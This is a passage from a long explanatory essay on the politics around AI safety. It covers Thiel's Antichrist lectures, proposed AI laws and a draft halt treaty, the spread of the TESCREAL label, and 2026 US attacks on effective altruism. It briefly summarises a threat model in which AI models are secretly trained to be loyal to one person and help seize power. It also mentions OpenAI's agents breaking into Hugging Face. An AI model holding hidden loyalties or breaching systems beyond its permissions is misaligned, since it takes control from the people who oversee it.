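Peter Thiel makes the accusation in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. The sold-out lectures were meant to be off the record, but The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) reported them from recordings.

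Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but today would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo quotes him naming "someone like Greta or Eliezer" as examples, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he also named Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government to stop science.

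Thiel's argument does not depend much on the theology. He argues that people frightened of a catastrophe will accept emergency powers, and that if the danger is worldwide, those powers will be too. The Antichrist could therefore rise by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. In an earlier interview, the Hoover Institution's interviewer read Thiel a line from Bostrom's paper about the need for effective global governance. Thiel answered that the secular choice between "one world or none" and the religious choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon" were somehow the same.

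Governments have often used emergencies to expand their power, and they do not always give it back. Thiel is right that people who write about existential risks should count a permanent world tyranny among them, but Bostrom did so in 2002. The tyranny Bostrom described, an ecological movement with a surveillance state, closely resembles Thiel's Antichrist.

Thiel also gets Bostrom's aim wrong. Bostrom considers a general halt to research unrealistic and says that surveillance and global governance would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development". Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, but in his *Time* essay he considered exempting AI that solves problems in biology, so he does not want to stop all science either.

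In July 2026 Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the Antichrist in the religious magazine *First Things*. They drew on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a popular humanitarian who brings peace. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He also argues that the theory closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of an AI law with someone who thinks its supporters are helping the Antichrist.

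Thiel has a financial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make him wrong. He co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments, and Douthat has suggested to him that an Antichrist might find its technology useful. According to Reason, Thiel also complained in the lectures that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and he counted tax treaties and financial surveillance as features of an Antichrist-like system. He seems much more worried about governments monitoring bank accounts than about the surveillance that Palantir's software makes possible.

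Thiel's friend Joe Lonsdale argues in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that old ideas like the Antichrist can help people think about new problems. Yudkowsky, quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, said that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief.

### What AI safety groups ask for

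Most of the policies that AI safety groups backed in 2025 and 2026 have little to do with world government. They differ greatly in the powers they would create:

| Policy | New power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Fine companies that publish no safety plan or break their own | A state's attorney general |
| Incident reports | Demand prompt notice of serious failures | A state agency |
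| Independent audits | Inspect a company's safety records | Outside auditors |
| Licensing | Refuse permission to train or release a model | A national regulator |
| Worldwide halt | Close data centres, track chips and punish violations, if necessary by force | Major powers and international inspectors |

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers the first two rows. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size, but the law does not let California block a model.

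New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a 72-hour reporting deadline. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have added annual audits and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Restaurants, airlines and drug companies already follow stricter rules than these. Requiring AI companies to publish a safety plan, as SB 53 does, is not authoritarian in any useful sense, even if the law is badly written or regulation should be left to the federal government. The requirement also gives the public information that only the companies had before.

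Audits give outsiders more power, because an auditor sees confidential material and a bad report could do a company a lot of damage. A government that wanted to punish a company for its politics could pressure its auditors. Licensing would make this much easier, since officials could refuse the company a license. Andreessen's worry about a few approved companies applies most to licensing, which would also give incumbents the greatest advantage.

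Many advocates also want an international agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Its signatories ranged from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who would not normally support a world government. Requiring public buy-in is democratic in spirit, but the statement does not specify how to measure it or who would decide whether it was strong enough.

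### Power without regulation

AI safety advocates reply that leaving AI alone could also produce a tyranny. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought, explains how this could happen. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse to obey. If AI systems and robots could do their jobs, a ruler or company executive would no longer need so many people's cooperation. Someone inside an AI company might also secretly train its models to be loyal to him or her, and those models could end up running much of a government or an army.

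MacAskill helped to found Forethought, so longtermists are among the people writing about this danger. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against AI systems that help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. These measures would limit the heads of AI companies as well as presidents. Gebru and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, but they don't share the speculation about future AI.

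This is a good answer to the claim that regulation always concentrates power. It is a weaker defence of the worldwide halt, because a halt would put the most powerful computers under the control of whoever supervised them.

A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 shows how far enforcement might have to go. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost well under a million dollars, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky describes the ban as a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre, which makes it sound much narrower.

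The draft also bans research that would make it easier to build superintelligence, including some work on more efficient algorithms. Inspectors would have to find out what scientists were studying, and governments would have to stop them from publishing some of it. States already restrict research on nuclear weapons, but AI research is spread across thousands of companies and universities, and much of it has ordinary uses.

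These restrictions follow from a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1945, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a given AI system, so Yudkowsky wanted a limit on computing power that would fall over time. If the ban on research failed and dangerous AI eventually became possible on an ordinary computer, it would closely resemble Bostrom's bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, and full enforcement would require monitoring individuals.

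Supporters can answer that a halt would still give researchers time, perhaps decades, in which they might learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could reasonably accept inspectors in universities to gain that time, but it would be just as reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 1% to refuse, particularly since the governments running the inspections would also decide when to end them.

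## How did the eugenics charge travel from social media to newspapers and journals?

The eugenics charge reached newspapers and journals mostly through the acronym TESCREAL, which journalists were using almost a year before the paper explaining it was published. Until then, they could not check the paper's evidence, so they relied on what Gebru and Torres said in talks, interviews and posts. The articles that followed added very little evidence about eugenics, and some hardly mentioned it, so the acronym spread much further than the charge did.

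### From a lecture hall to the *Financial Times*

Gebru was making the argument in public before the acronym TESCREAL caught on. On 15 February 2023 she told about 150 people at Stanford that AGI has roots in first-wave eugenics and that both "talk about utopia and apocalypse", according to *Utopia for Whom?* (2023) in The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper. She also argued that transhumanism is inherently discriminatory, because anyone who defines an enhanced human creates a hierarchy. The report does not contain the acronym.

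Torres explained the acronym TESCREAL in a Twitter thread that March, while the paper was under review. Gebru spoke at Middlebury College in Vermont on 24 April, according to *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures* (Ellingwood, 2023). Greenburg, who also heard the talk, wrote in *Introduction to Dr. Timnit Gebru* that TESCREAL has direct origins in eugenics, but that the "specifics of the categories don't matter as much". For those specifics, Greenburg linked to a thread by an expert on the topic, presumably Torres. So even a sympathetic student who had just heard the talk was starting to lose the distinctions between the seven movements.

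The press picked it up within days. *Business Insider* included Gebru and Torres's criticism in a profile of Altman on 27 April. Dave Troy devoted a column in the *Washington Spectator* to the acronym on 1 May, and Anjana Ahuja described it in the *Financial Times* on 10 May. Torres published a long explanation in *Truthdig* on 15 June. Hughes and Sennesh had published their rebuttal three days earlier, so critics were also arguing about a paper the public could not read.

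Two events that autumn gave writers new reasons to use the label. In October Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he condemns people who want to slow AI down, and two writers in *Current Affairs* called it a "perfect example" of TESCREAL ideologies. In November OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back a few days later. Journalists wanted to explain why some of the board feared AI so much, and TESCREAL was a ready-made explanation. *Scientific American* published an essay on TESCREAL by the novelist Charles Stross on 20 December, and *Prospect* published one by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman on 16 January 2024 that began with the fight at OpenAI.

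Academics also used the term TESCREAL before *First Monday* published the paper. In December 2023, the *Journal of Psychedelic Studies* published an article with TESCREAL in its title. The philosopher Yogi Hale Hendlin used the label in a book review for the journal *Biosemiotics* on 1 April 2024, two weeks before the paper came out.

Gebru and Torres talked about their work before it was published, so its conclusion became familiar before anyone outside could examine the argument for it. Discussing unpublished work was not unusual, since peer review is slow and AI was in the news.

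The paper finally appeared in a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that mainstream computer science publications seem "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". If they are right, critics of the AI industry had good reason to publish elsewhere. But publishing elsewhere may have meant that the computer scientists best placed to dispute the paper's claims about their field never saw it.

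### Wider coverage from 2024 to 2026

By June 2024 Brennan thought the TESCREAL concept was "beginning to go mainstream", and named *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times* in an *Asterisk* essay as publications that had endorsed it. The *Guardian*'s report on Manifest came out the same month. *MIT Technology Review* included TESCREAL in a long feature on the meaning of "AI" in July, and the French satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo* presented it in August as a futurist ideology spreading among Silicon Valley's elites. The Canadian broadcaster CBC covered the subject in January 2025.

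Danyl McLauchlan, a politics writer and an early sceptic in the press, discussed the concept on Radio New Zealand in July 2024. He said that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists, who generally want to help the poor, are astounded to find themselves described as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

Religion News Service published its report in May 2026. That September, Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, ran an essay by Nathalie Maréchal on the "cult of AI". In October, the Reactionary Politics Research Network, a group of academics who study the far right, published an article by Diana Wallens arguing that warnings about rogue AI hide the industry's reactionary aims.

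### What the articles added

Five of these articles show how much new evidence the coverage produced, and how seldom readers heard from anyone who disagreed:

| Article | New material | Critics of the concept | People under the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troy, May 2023 | Claims about Russian cosmism and Putin's circle | Mentions that some people reject the link to eugenics, without naming any | Musk, Bankman-Fried, MacAskill, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
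| Stross, December 2023 | The politics of early science fiction | None | Musk, Bezos, Thiel, Zuckerberg, Andreessen |
| Zuckerman, January 2024 | An analysis of the websites used to train AI | None | AI "doomers" and accelerationists |
| Religion News Service, May 2026 | New interviews | Lazar and Brennan, with Torres's answers | The seven movements, though the critics dispute the grouping |
| Maréchal, September 2026 | Examples of Musk's conduct | Colleagues who dislike the acronym | Musk and other technology billionaires |

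The Religion News Service piece was the only one of the five to quote a named critic of the concept. The other four are opinion pieces, whose writers don't normally have to ask their targets for comment. But opinion pieces did much to spread the label, so someone who followed the early coverage could easily have missed the objections.

Hardly any of the new material concerns eugenics. Troy mentions it in one cautious sentence of *Understanding TESCREAL*, reporting that some people suggest fears of superintelligence mirror ideas from race science and eugenics, and that others reject this. Zuckerman's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, published in Prospect, does not use the word. His main evidence is a *Washington Post* study of 15 million websites used to train AI systems, in which he sees a strong bias towards American and British sources. That is a good reason to worry about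 whose knowledge chatbots reproduce, whether or not transhumanism influenced anyone at OpenAI.

Stross makes a new argument about eugenics in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*. He says eugenics was pervasive in science fiction until the 1980s, and that today's billionaires absorbed the genre's assumptions as teenagers. His main example is John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971 and held racist views. This lineage is entirely separate from the one through Huxley. Stross knows the genre's history well, but he gives no example of a billionaire who got an opinion about heredity from it, and he says these readers seem unaware of the ideology in the books they enjoyed.

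The replies to Stross were mostly about science fiction and rich people, and the exchange did not establish whether longtermism has anything to do with eugenics. In Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, the economist Noah Smith agreed that readers sometimes take a warning as advice. After Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* as a cautionary tale about bond trading, fans asked him how to get into the business. But Smith thought Stross had drifted from this argument into a very different one. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the billionaires, arguing that they had greatly advanced society.

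Writers who knew these movements mainly through Gebru and Torres also made mistakes in summarising them, most of all with cosmism. In their 2023 conversation for Truthdig, Torres said that cosmism goes back to nineteenth-century Russia but that the paper focuses on the modern version associated with Goertzel. Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until she and Torres read an early book on AGI for the paper. Troy and Stross both describe the Russian version instead. Troy points out that Putin's chief of staff admires one of the Russian cosmists, and asks readers to consider TESCREAL's "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda". The link he draws between TESCREAL and the Kremlin therefore depends largely on a version of cosmism that Gebru and Torres had set aside.

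Stross also wrote that effective altruism discounts relieving present-day suffering, but effective altruists donate to fight malaria. Wallens (2026) writes in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It* that Extropians think human cloning is the best way to improve humanity. Torres's own list of their values includes "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation" but not cloning.

Wallens is also much less careful than Gebru and Torres about whom she accuses. They wrote that not everyone connected with the AGI race holds these ideologies, but she writes that TESCREAL's adherents promote the old eugenicists' "white supremacist and patriarchal worldview as an objective truth". She cites Gebru and Torres for this, so a reader might think their research established it.

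### How the label widened

The label "TESCREAList" was loosely defined from the beginning. In the first few paragraphs of an explanation in Truthdig, Torres defines it as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later in the article, Torres applies it to anyone "linked to more than one" of them. A nurse who gives to malaria charities on effective altruist advice and reads LessWrong would count under the second definition but almost certainly not under the first.

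In their public conversation, Gebru also suggested adding accelerationists to the acronym, and Torres joked that it might need to get "even clunkier". They left the acronym unchanged but applied it to accelerationists anyway.

Musk was easy to include because he had called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy" and shared a paper by Bostrom with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". But including him also associated the label with his politics and companies, and other writers extended it to people with much weaker connections. Stross's list of billionaires includes Zuckerberg, for spending $10 billion on a virtual world, and Bezos, for wanting giant habitats in orbit, though neither is known for longtermism.

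The article in the *Journal of Psychedelic Studies* went furthest from the original subject. Its author, Neşe Devenot, argued that financial and technology elites promote psychedelic drugs as treatments for mental illness as part of a project that justifies growing inequality, and that TESCREAL is central to their worldview. Devenot may be right that investors exaggerate what the drugs can do, but investors would have an obvious motive to do so even without a theory about posthumans.

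During the 2024 election, writers applied the TESCREAL label to Donald Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley. In August the *Hollywood Reporter* connected it with Thiel and other technology executives who backed Trump's campaign. In October the political scientist Filip Bialy called Trump and J. D. Vance a "transhumanist ticket". Gebru and Torres have also linked Trump's campaign and second presidency to TESCREAL ideals, largely because of Trump's work with Musk. In 2026 Trump's officials began attacking effective altruism, although the label had been applied to both sides.

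The following spring Vagle (2025), in *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, listed TESCREAL together with rationalism and neoreaction, a far-right movement opposed to democracy. He wrote that proponents of these philosophies want to dismantle the universities and the mainstream press and replace democracy with a monarchy led by a chief executive. That is a fair description of the neoreactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin but a very poor one of Ord or Singer, and neoreaction is not among the seven TESCREAL movements. Maréchal is more precise, treating the "AI cult" and neoreaction as two separate parts of what she calls technofascism.

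Wallens extends the label to people who warn that AI could kill everyone, including employees who left AI companies to say so. She asks why the companies don't shut down their systems if they believe the warnings. This is a good objection to raise with chief executives, but it doesn't apply to employees who have resigned. Wallens grants that individual whistleblowers may have various motives, but still traces their claims to TESCREAL.

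She also quotes the scholar Sherryl Vint, who calls the bundle a "fuzzy logic set" with fluid borders. That description is accurate, and real movements often have fluid borders. But the label covers Zuckerberg's virtual world, psychedelic investors, Trump's campaign and people who quit their jobs over AI safety, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about anyone's views on heredity.

### What helped it spread

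Torres and Gebru coined the word for convenience. While writing their paper, they found that they could hardly mention anyone without a long explanation. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, knew Goertzel, was close to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Gebru said that all this kept them from getting to the point. The word also lets a journalist with an 800-word limit avoid such explanations.

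When a writer puts Bostrom and Bengio in the same category, Bostrom's racist email can seem to count against Bengio too.

Gebru and Torres also made very good sources. Gebru was well known for her dispute with Google. Torres had spent a decade inside the movement and could explain it in plain language. Torres also cites a 2023 survey that ranked them sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk. Both appeared on Troy's podcast. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres explained Extropianism and cosmism to an interviewer who knew little about either. Doug Henwood interviewed Torres for a *Jacobin* podcast, and the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against new forms of eugenics, shared the interview with its readers. The host of Truthout's *AI Won't Overthrow Us, but It Will Optimize the Capitalist Death Machine* referred listeners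 to an earlier conversation with Torres about longtermism, which the host called "cult-ish".

Torres has also written much of the coverage. Truthdig published at least three more of Torres's articles on these themes in 2025, including one about a book on human extinction caused by AI, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI.

Gebru's institute, DAIR, then gathered the favourable coverage on a web page about the paper. The page links to the *Financial Times* column, Zuckerman's article and Troy's podcast, but not to any of the replies. A reader could take this coverage as independent support for the paper, though Zuckerman and Troy both took the acronym from its authors. The page also links to a Politico story about a cryptocurrency billionaire's gift to the Future of Life Institute, under the heading "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation". Politico's summary describes the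 institute as a nonprofit pushing for strict AI safety rules.

Scandals made the charge easier to believe. FTX had collapsed four months before Torres's thread, and Bostrom's email and the *Nya Dagbladet* affair had both come out in January 2023. Torres had found the email in the Extropian archive. Two months after the paper, the *Guardian*'s report on Manifest described people from these circles sharing a venue with a self-described liberal eugenicist, which made the paper's claim about surviving attitudes more plausible.

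Mockery also helped spread the charge. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* mockingly presented Gebru's talk on eugenics and AGI as one of the most remarkable things its author had ever come across. Pirate Wires is popular with technology investors and their admirers, few of whom would otherwise have heard of the talk.

### What its targets did with the label

Andreessen is the best-known person to adopt the label. For a while in 2023, he described himself on his Twitter profile as a "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList" and as an AI accelerationist. Zuckerman and Torres both reported this, and Zuckerman wrote that Andreessen had "embraced" the term.

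Andreessen was probably joking, at least in part. People often adopt an opponent's insult for themselves, and "embracer of variance" does not sound like a serious statement of belief. But his enthusiasm for interstellar travel and greater human intelligence is sincere, so the label fits his hopes fairly well. He did not mention eugenics in the profile, so it should not be treated as an admission about it. He also could not speak for Yudkowsky or the effective altruists, whose worries about AI he has ridiculed for years.

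### How far it has not reached

On 2 November 2026, more than three years after the Twitter thread, Torres published "The Media Is Failing Us", which they called a "desperate plea to journalists". Torres complains that major outlets keep giving space to people in the TESCREAL movement without explaining what those people believe. Examples include Bostrom and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who both appeared in the *New York Times* the month before. Torres lists seven questions that any journalist covering AI extinction should be able to answer from memory, beginning with what the acronym means.

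Torres names only Kelsey Piper, Shakeel Hashim and Ezra Klein as examples of the "handful" of journalists who know about the movement. Piper is an effective altruist and Hashim used to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so neither would have needed to learn about it from Torres.

Torres's complaint is fairly good evidence that most reporters do not use the idea, because Torres has every reason to want it to look successful, although a plea for attention naturally emphasizes the lack of it. Maréchal noticed the same thing independently. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026), she writes that most political and media elites avoid the subject, and that policy staff then assume it can't be important. Until 2025, she had dismissed these beliefs as too strange to bother with. Some of her colleagues in civil society dislike the acronym, so she offers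 alternatives, such as Becker's "ideology of technological salvation" and media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset".

Most of the available figures on how far the label has spread are for single posts, though good counts of citations or searches would settle the question. A week after the plea, Torres (2026) was more cheerful in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.) One sign of progress was a set of homemade magazines about TESCREAL in Seattle. A post celebrating them had about 2,500 views. In October a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus had reached 31,500 views. Marcus credited Torres in it with having long warned that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Both view counts are small for a subject that was on front pages all year.

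Torres's other sign was a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, which Torres discusses under the heading "NYT: Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". The heading is Torres's interpretation. In the passages Torres describes, the reporters cover Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, and how Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil influenced his thinking. Such reporting supports the claim that these movements shaped AI companies, but reporters can write it without accepting that the movements form a single ideology, let alone a eugenic one.

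The people Torres criticises have had more success with the press. In September, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, Torres wrote that AI safety had "officially gone mainstream" and suspected a coordinated effort to publicise his departure. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) describes talking with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". The institute might also publish Torres's book on the movement, since Bloomsbury can't release it until spring 2028. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, Torres hoped the institute could influence young progressives entering Congress.

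Eugenics has meanwhile become less prominent in how Torres introduces the subject. In the plea to journalists, Torres explains TESCREAL as the "dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley" and says it aims to fill the universe with digital posthumans. This explanation doesn't mention eugenics. Torres mainly wants reporters to understand the danger that our species will die out if the AI companies succeed.

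## Why did US officials begin attacking effective altruism in 2026?

US officials began attacking effective altruism during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's AI. They widened the attack in September 2026, when regulation of AI suddenly looked more likely. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that tens of millions of people read, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Officials and their allies called effective altruism un-American, dystopian and cultish. They do not seem to have accused it of eugenics.

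### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes this accusation alongside the Pentagon's mid-September posts, but it came more than six months before them and concerned a contract.

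*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's refusal to let the military use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "all lawful uses", but Amodei rejected the phrase because US law permits domestic surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says the department needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He suggests that the free market and conversations with industry can deal with any harm.

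The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect blacklisted it. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as retaliation, but Michael said an appeal still pending in Washington mattered more. He said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Amodei, who was telling an elected government what it could do with a military tool. But a company can normally decline to sell on terms it dislikes, and effective altruism isn't needed to explain the two limits, since many people who have never thought about the distant future object to mass surveillance. The dispute is also a poor example of the alleged authoritarianism, because Anthropic was the side trying to restrict surveillance.

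### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself, and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

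*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within days. That was 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, received. Timing was part of the reason. The newsletter Obsolete points out that the warning was not news to people in the industry, but the public had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

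Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that he was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan to continue building AI.

Two days after the resignation, Michael dismissed the warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change", and other fears that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". The conservative site Townhall had already published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, with a headline describing the story as having become "a lot more complicated".

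People often suspect that such warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. According to *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026), Coxon told Axios that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he would not profit if his words raised the company's value. That rules out the simplest financial motive, but he might still want influence.

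Others followed him. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind, saying humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophe. Josh Engels, who had worked on safety there, announced he had left three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development, and AI safety was becoming a concern for both parties in Congress.

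This was a political problem for the Trump administration two months before the midterm elections. Forlini reports that the administration wanted to prevent AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Trump could present effective altruists as a fringe, which he could hardly do with Altman and Musk. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Nobody in the administration has admitted to this motive, but the timing fits it well.

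### Sankar's essay

The most developed version of the attack came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press on 14 September, Sankar (2026) argued that effective altruism is the "unseen force" behind discussion of AI safety.

The essay opens with Coxon's resignation, but Sankar's wider complaint is about the movement's impartiality. He writes that if everyone counts equally, effective altruists see no reason to favor one country or species over others, or today's children over the countless generations after them. He argues that overlapping institutions and fortunes are financing a struggle over who controls the future, and that the people behind them agree only that his readers should not control it. He calls effective altruists who warn of doom "the Leninist vanguard of the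 algorithmic age", a reference to Lenin's belief that a small "vanguard" of revolutionaries understood where history was going and could force everyone else to comply.

Kanchwala adds that he treats Bankman-Fried's promise to give away his fortune as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest.

His account of impartiality fairly, if unsympathetically, describes what many effective altruists believe. The comparison with Lenin is much weaker. Lenin's party seized power and banned its rivals, whereas AI safety groups lobby legislators who can reject their proposals. The laws these groups have won mostly require companies to publish information. Coxon gave up his job and appealed to the public. The comparison applies better to a worldwide halt to AI development.

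Sankar also has an interest in the outcome. Palantir sells AI software to governments, including the Pentagon, and had already been forced to move its work on Maven, a military AI programme, away from Anthropic. Rules that slowed AI or limited its military uses could reduce the company's business. The Free Press's editors presented the essay as a counterweight to other recent pieces, including warnings by the historian Niall Ferguson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, so at least its regular readers had seen opposing views.

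### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

On the same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during a live panel and told him that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, so it would lose more from a slowdown than almost any other company. Scribner reports that on social media, Trump compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

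Early that week the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" The post came from @DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who was still fighting Anthropic over the blacklisting. Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

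David Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised Trump, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the country. He had been using the phrase since at least November 2025, so he was not reacting to Coxon. Fortune (2025) reported that month that he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Investors like Sacks generally do better if the public trusts AI.

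Donors linked to effective altruism have spent heavily on AI safety for years, and the public should know who pays for research and lobbying. But Sacks needs to show that this spending caused the public's distrust, and people have more obvious reasons to distrust AI, such as worries about their jobs and privacy.

The administration's best argument, as Scribner summarises it, was that the outlook associated with effective altruism would risk letting China win the AI race. This is a serious objection to the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an international slowdown that also bound China. Trump had quickly rejected such a slowdown too.

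### Was Coxon's resignation a media operation?

The day after Sankar's essay appeared, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel claimed in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Gebru and Torres treat Goertzel as the main representative of modern cosmism, so one of the people they put in the TESCREAL bundle was accusing another part of it of manipulating the public.

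Goertzel argues that Coxon had been worried about AI long before he worked on it, took jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic to change them from inside, and then chose the best moment to leave. His evidence is mostly biographical:

- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.
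- 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has for years advised people to work at the leading AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon told *TIME* that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027", had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work.

If the details are right, Coxon's fear of AI was not sudden, which matters to people who found him convincing because he seemed to have no prior commitment. But a scholarship four years earlier does not show that anyone planned his resignation, and people who fear AI are likely both to apply for such scholarships and to resign. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that working inside the companies "isn't a stupid idea". Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he has a stake in defeating people who want to stop it.

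Stronger evidence came on 24 September, when Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that DEY., a public relations firm for many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares of MIRI in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

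The bookings for Coxon prove little by themselves, because someone with a post that 100 million people have read may well need help with interview requests. His denial is a bigger problem, because if the report is right, he misled people about the help he had. The bookings for Soares matter most, because they suggest that somebody in AI safety knew the date beforehand. But all of this comes from unnamed sources, and a person can know that a friend or ally is about to resign without having arranged it.

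In the week Coxon resigned, Obsolete dismissed claims of this kind as "conspiracy theories." Goertzel and Pirate Wires had not yet published their accounts, so the dismissal does not address their evidence. Torres also suspected coordination, which shows that the idea appealed to critics with very different politics.

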